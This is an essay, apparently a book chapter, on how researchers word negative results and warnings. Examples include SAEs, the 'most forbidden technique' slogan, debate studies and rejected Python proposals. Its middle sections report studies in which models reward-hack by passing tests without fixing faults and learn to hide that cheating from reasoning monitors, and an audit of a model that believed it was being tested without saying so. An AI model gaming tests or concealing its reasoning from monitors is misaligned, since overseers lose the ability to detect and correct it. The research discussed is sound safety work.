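Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, also went back to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. This was a single project, not a change of policy at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap note that most current tools still depend on SAEs and their relatives, on directions such as probes, or on models that describe activations in words.

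In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as SAEs had in 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepMind's SAE probes learned from labels and the neurons didn't. Still, two quite different ways of dividing up a model have now done worse than such classifiers on much the same task, which makes it more likely that Marks's objection was right and that the 2025 result was only partly about SAEs.

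The warning's main prediction, that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon, has held up for twenty months. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had also shifted away from breaking models down into interpretable parts and toward research that could help with safety within 18 months. Researchers still need tools that find the unexpected, but SAEs now have a rival for that purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in plain English. They used these models in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find cases where it believed it was being tested but did not say so. The paper's co-authors include both Kantamneni, who had found SAEs wanting, and Marks, who had disputed what such findings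 meant.

Later events can settle every part of the post except the claim that the field was over-invested in SAEs. Leading teams have moved away from SAEs, but the post probably encouraged some of that movement, and nobody knows what they would have found if they had kept working on them.

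## The slogan "the most forbidden technique"

DeepMind's researchers cut back their work on sparse autoencoders because the results didn't justify the effort. It is harder to convince people that a technique does harm, because it may look very successful to those who try it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* gave one such technique a lasting name in March 2025.

The "most forbidden technique" is training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts training on a model's final output. But he wrote that developers should never train on what a tool shows them about how the model arrived at that output.

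His reason is that developers need the tool to notice misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for a clean reading, developers can't tell from that reading whether the model has started to behave better or still misbehaves in a way the tool no longer detects.

Yudkowsky had already made this argument in 2022, when he wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He said that such training would partly produce better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect, but he did not say how much of each to expect.

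### What OpenAI had advised

Mowshowitz was commenting on a new OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In it, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the first model's actions. When the researchers also used the second model's verdicts in training, the first model initially became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

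Their advice was narrower than the slogan. They recommended against applying "strong" pressure directly to the written reasoning of the most advanced reasoning models "until they are better understood", and hoped that later research would find a safe way to do it. The advice was limited to one kind of model and a certain amount of pressure, and it included a vague condition for reopening the direction.

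Mowshowitz quoted these passages, but he praised the paper for explaining why people must never do this at all. He also extended the ban to indirect pressure, which he took to include any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model, even repairing a faulty training task that the monitor helped to find. Baker and colleagues had also raised the possibility of indirect pressure, but had found no evidence of it. If Mowshowitz is right, almost every developer who reads a model's reasoning and acts on it is using the forbidden technique to some degree. Yet he called the pressure from such tools "precious" and told readers to use it wisely, which is hard to reconcile with never using it.

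### An accidental penalty at Google

Google later ran a small test of the argument by mistake when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions also became 26% more common, according to the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

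The 61% figure comes from counting words, and it overstates how much the model stopped disclosing. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a period at the start of training and, going by the 26% figure, 126 in a similar period at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only a tenth, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by how often the model mentioned cheating would have thought it was going well.

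This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any production model. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's result is good evidence for the part of the slogan about written reasoning. But the slogan covers every tool for inspecting a model, including probes that read its activations, and the run did not test those.

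### The dispute over Goodfire

In early 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay about using interpretability in training. In the forum thread *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a reader applied Mowshowitz's phrase to the company's plan, said people had repeatedly warned against such training, and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One reply said Goodfire's approach seemed different from the usual case because the company wanted to split each training update into meaningful parts and choose which to apply. Another answered that this would help only if people could correctly interpret every part, which they can't. A third compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

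That comparison turns a warning about expected damage into a claim that the technique cannot work. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines without examining them because a well-established law rules them out. Mowshowitz's argument gives a reason to expect damage, and the OpenAI experiment is an example of that damage, but neither proves that every version must fail.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, also replied in the thread and expanded his comment into *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks Mowshowitz's argument is "100% right" about the straightforward way of training language models, but that human brains do something similar with less damage. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must respond to that belief and feed the result into the system that shapes their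 desires. This doesn't directly teach people to hide the belief from themselves, because they learn what is true mainly by predicting the world, separately from learning what they want. Byrnes called an AI version of this "not-obviously-doomed" and worth studying. Within days, he added a note that the separation wasn't complete, since a plan that happened to avoid detection could still become more common.

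### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the post on sparse autoencoders, defended the research more broadly in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He had worked in the area, as had people in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at the research organisation FAR. His argument has four main premises.

**The name covers several practices.** A developer might reward a model for a clean reading of its internals, let training adjust the internals directly to produce one, or alter the internals while the model learns. Nanda worries more when developers keep updating the tool during training, because this puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any similar tool. If they train against one fixed tool, they may be able to build another that works afterward. He also thinks that using a model's internals to teach it tidier programming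 is much less likely to spoil an audit for deception than using them to train deception away.

Developers can't measure good behaviour directly, so all training rewards a substitute for it, such as answers that people rate highly. Nanda sees no basic reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), he objects even to training on ratings of a model's outputs, because that rewards bad behaviour that looks good. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives both views some support, because it found that training on outputs alone can also make a model's reasoning less revealing.

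**The important facts are unknown.** Nanda doesn't know whether training against one tool breaks other kinds of tools, or how well a replacement would work. He also questions how much would be lost if the tools broke, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models and considers the use of interpretability in companies' safety reports experimental.

**Research is the way to find out, and it is safe enough to do now.** He expected leading companies to add these methods to their training systems only for a large benefit, because doing so would be very inconvenient.

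Google's accident doesn't contradict the first three premises, because it concerned written reasoning. The last premise depends on what companies do with the findings, and the most serious replies were about that.

### What the critics objected to

One commenter said that Nanda had misdescribed the criticism. As the commenter understood it, people objected to Goodfire planning to charge leading AI companies for help using model internals in training. Nanda thought this would be a poor business because it would have about five possible customers, who could redo the work themselves. He was also "pretty sure" from talking to Goodfire that it was not the main plan. Someone replied that this was a relief, but that they would have to see who the customers turned out to be. Another commenter still couldn't see where else investors expected the company's profits to come from.

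So the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Nanda was defending experiments, while this critic objected to selling the results to particular buyers. The slogan obscured this difference because "technique" can refer to either. Nobody takes "never drink and drive" as a ban on testing drunk drivers in a simulator, since the danger is clearly on the road. But an experiment with a training method may use much the same code as the dangerous application, so anyone warning against the method has to specify which one they mean.

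Commenters also disputed the claim that companies would find the methods too inconvenient. One estimated that the engineering would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that the simplest version would be "only fairly annoying rather than very annoying", which weakens his case that there was little immediate risk.

The most important objection was that training on a model's internals could leave developers without a held-out test, meaning a measurement they keep out of training so that they can check what training did. A company that trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and, if that fails, its internals. Once the company has trained on the internals as well, finding no problem there might only mean that they have become harder to read.

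To illustrate the value of this test with invented numbers, suppose that 100 training runs would produce 60 sound models, 36 with a fault that a tool can detect, and 4 with a fault that it misses. A developer who uses the tool only for testing discards the 36 and keeps 64, of which 4 (6.25%) are faulty. If the developer trains against the tool instead, training might repair 30 of the 36 and merely hide the fault in the other 6. All 100 models would then pass, and 10% would be faulty. But if training repaired 35 and hid the fault in only one, 5% would be faulty, slightly less than with testing alone.

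More generally, if the tool would detect a fault in a share *c* of models and miss one in a share *u*, testing alone leaves a share *u*/(1 − *c*) of the surviving models faulty. Training against the tool does better only if the fraction of detectable faults that it hides is smaller than that number, which is 1 in 16 here. (The comparison flatters testing, since no company can afford to throw away a third of its largest models.)

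Nobody knows this fraction, as Nanda says, and measuring it takes a tool that has stayed out of training, as the critics say. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools and that some may keep working when others break. This is possible, but a company would have to establish it before relying on a second tool to check the first. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts parts of both positions. It tentatively favours more training on signals of good behaviour, and asks which signals developers should train on and which they should reserve for evaluation.

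Another critic expected companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody had already shown that it hid misbehaviour, and called this an "inverted burden of proof". Nanda answered that independent researchers could easily do such a study. If so, the critics themselves have a reason to want some of this research, because without it they would have little evidence to show a company tempted to use the method.

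### What the name left out

The slogan gave people a quick way to refer to a difficult argument. Yudkowsky had stated the argument three years earlier, but the reader who asked about Goodfire used Mowshowitz's phrase. Nobody can say how much the slogan helped the argument spread, because the slogan appeared alongside striking results from OpenAI.

Readers could also pick up the name without the reason for it. In August 2025, a Hacker News commenter, drewbeck, who was new to the idea, linked to Mowshowitz's post while discussing whether the idea applied to a method from Anthropic. The commenter thought it was specifically about written reasoning, and took the lesson to be that training on intermediate steps improves the steps but not the final results. Mowshowitz was worried about losing the ability to see misbehaviour, and he meant his warning to cover other tools too.

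The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, used much milder wording in an issue brief: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", where CoTs are the models' written reasoning. This advice is accurate and clearly limited, but a company under pressure can easily decide that all else is not equal.

One forum writer proposed calling the method the most "conditionally" forbidden technique. The writer would allow it if the company did no further capability training afterward, ran its safety evaluations on the version from before the technique was used, and released that version as widely as the new one. The idea was that repeated rounds of training would produce faults that the tool misses, while a single round at the end would only remove some existing faults. The writer was unsure about the plan and doubted that companies would shut down both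 versions if the older one misbehaved.

| Wording | What it covers | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Strong, direct pressure on the written reasoning of advanced models | When people understand the effects better |
| Mowshowitz | Training on any inspection tool | Never |
| Frontier Model Forum | Training written reasoning to look nice | When other considerations outweigh it |
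| "Conditionally forbidden" | Training on inspection tools | When the company meets the writer's conditions |

Adding "conditionally" tells readers that there are exceptions, but not what they are. A name about as short as Mowshowitz's phrase could include more of the scope. "Don't train on your only test" gives the reason and allows experiments with a second test, but it is less striking and might not have spread.

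The word "forbidden" is easier to justify for companies than for researchers. People usually notice when a method simply fails, but a company that trains against its own monitor sees the warnings disappear and may think it has fixed the problem. Mowshowitz also noted that much of the long-term harm would fall on other people. A researcher who experiments on a small model and checks it with a separate tool is in a different position, but "forbidden" covers that work too. As with *Perceptrons*, good support for a claim in one case made a broader claim seem more credible.

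### Whether "forbidden" attracted anyone

There is no evidence that the slogan led anyone to take up the technique, though calling something forbidden might make it more interesting, especially to researchers who like testing accepted opinions. Byrnes had long advocated research into his version, and Nanda described the area as a normal part of interpretability. The name did give people something to argue with, and by July 2026 somebody had written a post called "The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden". That suggests the phrase attracted readers, a much weaker effect than recruiting researchers.

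There is also little evidence that the slogan deterred useful research. Nanda feared that people were "tabooing" promising research, but he didn't identify anyone who had abandoned a project, and work in the area continued.

The known lapses at AI companies mostly look like accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the research group Redwood Research, describes several in which technical errors exposed the written reasoning of some Claude models, including Opus 4.6, to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's report, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company that accepts the slogan can still break the rule through a bug, so it also needs software that checks what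 each grader can read.

Redwood Research's account of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, is different. The cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid training on the reasoning, and a blunt rule might have helped.

Companies could also take too much comfort from following the rule. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quoted, agreed that it was probably better not to train against written reasoning, but worried that people saw this as a "panacea". A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its plans out of its written reasoning even if nobody had penalised it for including them.

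## Drafting a warning, with a worked example

A short summary at the top of a post can include a warning's reasons and limits, most of which a slogan leaves out. The researcher with the small-model detector now has to write such a summary. She and the details of her project are invented.

Her detector had 1 billion parameters, and the larger model was answering general-knowledge questions. She set the detector and the rule that flags long answers so that each wrongly flagged 10% of true answers. As in the large study from the earlier example, the detector caught 51% of false answers and the rule caught 50%. That gain was too small to justify training the detector. She then tried the detector on 1,000 false answers that were no longer than the true ones. It caught 11% of them, while random flagging would have caught about 10%.

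### Three summaries of the same result

If she wanted to sound positive, she might write:

> **Towards catching false answers with small models**
>
> Nobody has a reliable way to tell when a language model's answer is false. I trained a small detector that caught 51% of a larger model's false answers and did especially well on long ones. The code runs on a laptop. The gain over a simple baseline was not statistically significant, but I see many promising ways to extend this work.

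This draft would promote the direction, even though its figures are correct. Catching 51% looks like an achievement because she has left out that the rule caught 50%. The detector did well on long answers because it had learned little except length, so she has presented its main defect as a strength. A newcomer would conclude that the problem is important, unsolved and easy to start on.

On a worse day, she might write:

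> **Small models can't detect false answers**
>
> Using small models to check larger ones is a dead end. I spent four months on it and found no significant difference between a trained detector and a rule that flags long answers. Small models lack the knowledge to tell truth from falsehood. Don't waste your time on this.

This draft would deter more work than her evidence justifies. She tested one model on one task, but "can't" makes the warning a claim about every small model. She has no evidence about what small models know, and her last test suggests that the training data caused the problem.

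A summary that avoids both errors takes more words:

> **A small model trained to catch false answers didn't usefully beat flagging long ones**
>
> *December 2026.* I advise against repeating this project, because four months of work gained almost nothing over a one-line rule. I trained a 1-billion-parameter model to flag a larger model's false answers to general-knowledge questions. It caught 51% of them, and a rule that flags long answers caught 50% with as many false alarms. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.6 to 2.6 points, and I had decided beforehand that less than 3 points would not justify the training. The detector had mostly learned to recognise long answers, and it did about as well as chance when true and false answers were equally long. The idea would be worth another try with training data matched for length, though I'd put the chance of success at only one in four.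 I didn't test other uses of small models, such as sorting training data. I'd suggest the rule if you need a detector today, and building the length-matched dataset, which should take about two weeks, if you want a project. The rest of this post is long so that you can check my result, not because I recommend the method.

The title includes "usefully" because the interval allows for a gain of up to 2.6 points, so "did no better" would claim too much. A reader who decides to build the dataset has understood the summary correctly. The summary encourages two weeks of work that could settle the question instead of four months that probably wouldn't.

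Nobody has tested any of these elements on researchers choosing a project. In the table, "tested" means somebody varied the element and measured how other kinds of readers responded.

| Element | In the last summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in the title | "didn't usefully beat" | Carried over from retracted papers, where chatbots noticed "RETRACTED" in a title |
| Negation inside the claim | "didn't" | Guess, with slight support from language models |
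| Kind of verdict | Too little gain for the work | Carried over from Python's rejected proposals |
| What she tried, and for how long | One small model, four months | Guess |
| Result with an interval | −0.6 to 2.6 points | Tested by Chopra and colleagues on economists, using standard errors |
| Confidence | One chance in four | Guess |
| Why it failed | It learned length | Tested on readers of corrected myths |
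| Scope | Other uses untested | Guess, based on cases of over-deterrence |
| What to do instead | Use the rule or build the dataset | Carried over from advice on correcting myths |
| Reopening condition | Length-matched data | Carried over from computer science and Python |
| Date | December 2026 | Carried over from Python |

Even the tested elements have only changed what people believed or how they rated a study.

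### A title that survived later results

The title needs the most care, because people who come across a paper in a reference list see only its title. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives the method, the result, the participants and the task in ten words.

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks one. In this experiment, people wrote the arguments. The judges could look at the story for up to five minutes, and some of the time they also read an argument for each of two answers, followed by counter-arguments. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not significant.

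The same group had already published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). That title covered only single-turn debate, so adding a turn was an obvious next step.

The title is more careful than parts of the paper because it specifies two-turn debate. The abstract ends by suggesting that for reading comprehension "debate is not a helpful format", without limiting the claim to two turns. The conclusion is somewhat more cautious, leaving open that debate may help with highly technical tasks. But the title's "doesn't help" is still a little strong for a null result from 16 judges, and "didn't help" would have been safer.

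A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with questions from the same collection. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Two of the researchers had also worked on the two-turn paper, so its title evidently hadn't deterred them from studying debate further.

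Both results can be true. Michael and colleagues let debates run until the judge was satisfied, let judges ask questions, and hid the story except for passages that the debaters quoted. They also compared debate with a single expert, whereas Parrish and colleagues compared it with no arguments at all. Michael and colleagues' debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, so the "two-turn" limit may not have mattered most. Whether the judge can see the story is more likely to be the important difference, and the title doesn't mention it. An author can state the scope honestly without knowing which part of it will turn out to matter.

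*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also tested debate on technical tasks, using programming problems and logic puzzles with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, much as the second turn had added nothing in 2022.

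The newer results with human judges are mostly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged COVID-19 claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates about unfamiliar technologies raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

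The 2026 papers on weak AI judges have contradictory titles but compatible results. Carro and colleagues found that with debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite significant. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helped some models and not others. Someone who reads only "Weaker AI Models Do Not" might give up on a setting that works in some cases. The 2022 title has caused less trouble, and four years later Carro and colleagues still cited that work as a finding about "short debates without full information access".

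Parrish and colleagues also put the negation in the title's verb, so nobody can quote the claim without it. If they had called the paper "Debate Helps Humans Answer Hard Questions" and added in the abstract that this turned out to be false, people could have remembered the title and forgotten the correction. Language models may have a related difficulty. The forum post *negation neglect* is about models that fail to learn negations, and one commenter discusses training documents that deny a false fact in a separate prefix. My guess is that researchers make the same mistake when they skim a post.

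### Rejected proposals in Python

Anyone who wants to add a major feature to the Python programming language writes a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP, and the proposals that fail stay online. *PEP 1* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000) explains how they are labelled. "Rejected" means that the people in charge turned the proposal down. "Withdrawn" means that its author decided it was a bad idea or accepted that a rival proposal was better, and "Deferred" means that nobody is making progress on it. The header gives the label and the date of the proposal, and should also link to the decision.

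A few lines can hold several reasons and an alternative, as a rejection from March 2012 shows. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2012), turned down a proposal for a frozendict, a lookup table that a program can't alter after creating it. In *Reject PEP 416 (frozendict) with reasons why*, he wrote that few people used such tables, that programmers had other ways to get the main benefits, that any gain in speed was uncertain, and that one intended use, a security sandbox, was too hard to prove safe. He said the list wasn't exhaustive. He also suggested a read-only view of an ordinary table, which Python gained the same year.

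Van Rossum wrote in *proposed amendments to PEP 1* that there would be no reason to revive a rejected proposal unless the reason for rejecting it "becomes invalid". Another participant thought the records were there to stop people rehashing old subjects in the same way, not to keep new ideas out.

In November 2025, Stinner, who wrote the 2012 proposal, tried again with a colleague. *PEP 814* (Stinner and Na, 2025) included a section on what had changed. Python had gained several new ways of running tasks side by side, which made unalterable tables more useful. The sandbox was no longer a motive, and the read-only view had proved easy to get around. Python's Steering Council, which now makes these decisions, accepted the proposal in February 2026.

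The Python Steering Council seems to have responded to new facts, which is how a reopening condition is meant to work, but also to have weighed some of the old arguments differently. In its acceptance notice, *PEP 814*, the council asked for more modest claims about running tasks side by side and preferred to justify the feature by simpler benefits such as safe default values. The 2012 proposal had already listed that benefit. The record was still useful, because the proposers knew which objections to answer. The detector researcher should likewise expect that somebody may reopen her question for a reason she didn't list.

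Other rejections in the archive are much less informative. *PEP 3103* (van Rossum, 2006) compares designs for a "switch" statement, which chooses among several actions according to a value. Van Rossum rejected the idea in 2007 because a quick poll during his conference talk showed no popular support. The rejection notice is above the abstract, so readers see it before the original text, which still compares the designs over thousands of words and concludes that it is "too early to decide".

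*PEP 275* (Lemburg, 2001) had made a similar proposal. Its rejection notice gives only one reason, that PEP 3103 had already been rejected. Both rejections therefore rest on one show of opinion in a conference hall, and neither includes a technical objection that a later proposer could answer. The Python Steering Council later approved a larger feature that can do the same job (*Acceptance of Pattern Matching PEPs 634, 635, 636*).

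No office assigns such labels in alignment research, so an author has to supply her own. The date is especially useful here because a 1-billion-parameter model from 2026 may be a poor guide to what a model of that size can do in 2028.

### "Failed", "minor" and "speculative"

A label that covers several ideas at once is harder to get right. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* briefly describes what the author tried in each of three projects and why they stopped. One commenter thought the title slightly misleading, since every project had produced code and a write-up. In the next instalment, *my minor ai safety research projects q3 2025*, the author mentioned complaints about calling "negative, trivial or inconclusive results" failures, and switched to "minor".

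The complaint was fair, because those are different verdicts, but "minor" is a worse warning than "failed", since a minor project might have been a small success. A better revision would have kept "failed" where it applied and given each project its own verdict.

The entries mostly do this. In one, the author improved a lower-compute alternative to sparse autoencoders by 10% on one measure, but doubted that the results justified more time, especially with other work waiting. This makes it clear that the decision was about effort, and partly about the author's schedule. However, the post doesn't give the time spent on each project, so readers can't tell whether someone gave up after a weekend or after two months.

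Another entry shows that a warning without a reason can fail to deter someone. Neel Nanda had told the author that the question of how models memorise facts was "cursed". The author tried anyway, using a small model trained on random true-or-false facts, and concluded that its solution depended on coincidences among those facts, so there was no general meaning to find. That explanation might stop the next person, or prompt them to choose facts that aren't random.

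A disclaimer that covers a whole list has a similar weakness. One alignment researcher called a series of proposed techniques "speculative brainstorming" and said he had no confidence in any of them as research directions, though he hoped others would explore them. The disclaimer is honest and isn't presented as a warning, but it doesn't help a newcomer choose among the proposals. A colleague suggested explaining the intuition behind each idea and where the current description failed to capture it. The researcher had wanted something like this from other people. He had spent a long time on another writer's posts before finding the one assumption he would have rejected immediately.

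### A verdict on most of a field

In a single post, John Wentworth warned against most alignment research, which he called "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, Alice takes on a hard problem, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob works on debate, gets small results, and stays, so over the years the field fills up with people like him.

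The mechanism is plausible and deserves attention from anyone who funds research. But as Wentworth acknowledges, it would operate the same way if the easy problems were also the right ones. He mostly assumed that they are the wrong ones, because arguing this for each direction would take hundreds of pages. He also told the researchers he was criticising that they were not his audience. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

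Readers had trouble working out what the verdict covered. One argued that interpretability might grow into something that matters, and Wentworth largely agreed. He didn't include interpretability in the work he was criticising, and thought it might be on track to handle the core problems if the world had ten times as much time. Someone who read only the post could easily have missed that.

A physics doctoral student, close to the kind of recruit Wentworth had in mind, asked what to do next. The student's only lead was a well-known training programme, which sounded likely to lead to streetlighting. Some people recommended it, and another said it would use up the student's motivation. The post had explained whom to recruit but gave the recruits little to work on.

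Wentworth could be right about the field, even though warnings about single projects could never show it. But a broad verdict still needs to list the main directions it covers, with at least a sentence of reasons for each. Parrish and colleagues criticised one form of debate, and later researchers could check whether the criticism applied to their own form, which a debate researcher can't do from reading about Bob.

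### Who answers for a misreading

People disagree about whether the detector researcher would be responsible if somebody cited her careful summary as proof that small models are useless. In 2024, Stephen Casper criticised Anthropic for overselling its work on sparse autoencoders. He thought the company's publicity had contributed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

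A commenter called this unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Another put the blame entirely on the firm. Casper agreed that the researchers had described the remaining work well, but still wanted to know where the misconception had come from. He thought it "at least somewhat reasonable" to ask people to write defensively, so that their work is hard to misuse. He admitted that the request was annoying and might not be worth it.

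His critics are right that another sentence won't prevent deliberate misuse, because a lobbyist who needs a quotation will find one anyway. But the hurried newcomer doesn't want to misread anything, and one more sentence could save him four months. An author should therefore address the mistakes that careful, well-meaning readers are likely to make, and correct the others if she hears about them. When several such readers independently make the same mistake, the text is probably at fault.

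Arithmetic also helps assess Casper's worry about the time caveats take. Suppose 200 people read the summary, and a 60-word caveat takes each of them 15 seconds, or 50 minutes in total. If the caveat saves one person a month of work, or about 160 hours, it saves almost 200 times as much time as it takes. Even 20 such caveats would add only about 17 hours of reading time across all 200 people.

Reading time is therefore a weak argument against hedging. The stronger one is that hardly anybody will finish 1,200 words of caveats, and people who skim them may miss the verdict. Alex Turner had a point when he told his critic that one can hedge too much. The detector researcher can keep the caveats that would change what somebody works on in her summary and move the rest into the body of the post. Her summary mentions sorting training data because a reader might otherwise drop a project. If all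 her questions were in English, she could say so further down, unless she expects readers who work on other languages.

### Asking a few readers

Authors often can't see what is missing from their own drafts. One researcher who comments on junior colleagues' work describes asking them what the point of a section is when it isn't clear. The colleague often answers in one clear sentence that appears nowhere in the draft.

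Before publishing, the detector researcher could test her summary on five people who haven't heard about the project. They should include a newcomer looking for something to work on, who might be drawn to the direction, and someone with their own plans for a small model, who might be put off work the summary wasn't meant to discourage. She asks each of them what they would work on for the next four months, has them read the summary at their usual speed, and then asks again. Without the first answer, she couldn't tell whether the summary had made someone want to build a detector or they already wanted to. Asking "Is this clear?" is less useful, because people who have misread something usually think it was clear.

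If a share *p* of readers would make a mistake, the chance that at least one of *n* readers makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five readers, the chance is 83% for a mistake that 30% of people make, but only 23% for one that 5% make. Even if all five understand the summary, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 45% of readers getting it wrong. Testing a draft on five readers can find a common fault, but it can't show that the draft is safe or that one good draft is better than another.

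She could try a language model as an extra reader, but its reaction may differ from a researcher's. Spin influenced the models in the cancer study more than it influenced the clinicians, and a model isn't deciding what to work on in its own career.

Nobody has shown that this test improves research warnings, but it takes only an afternoon. Suppose one of the five says he would train a bigger detector, because 1 billion parameters sounds small. She could add that she tried only one size and expects a bigger model to pick up the same shortcut from the same data. Then she should show the new version to somebody else, because the first five already know what she meant.
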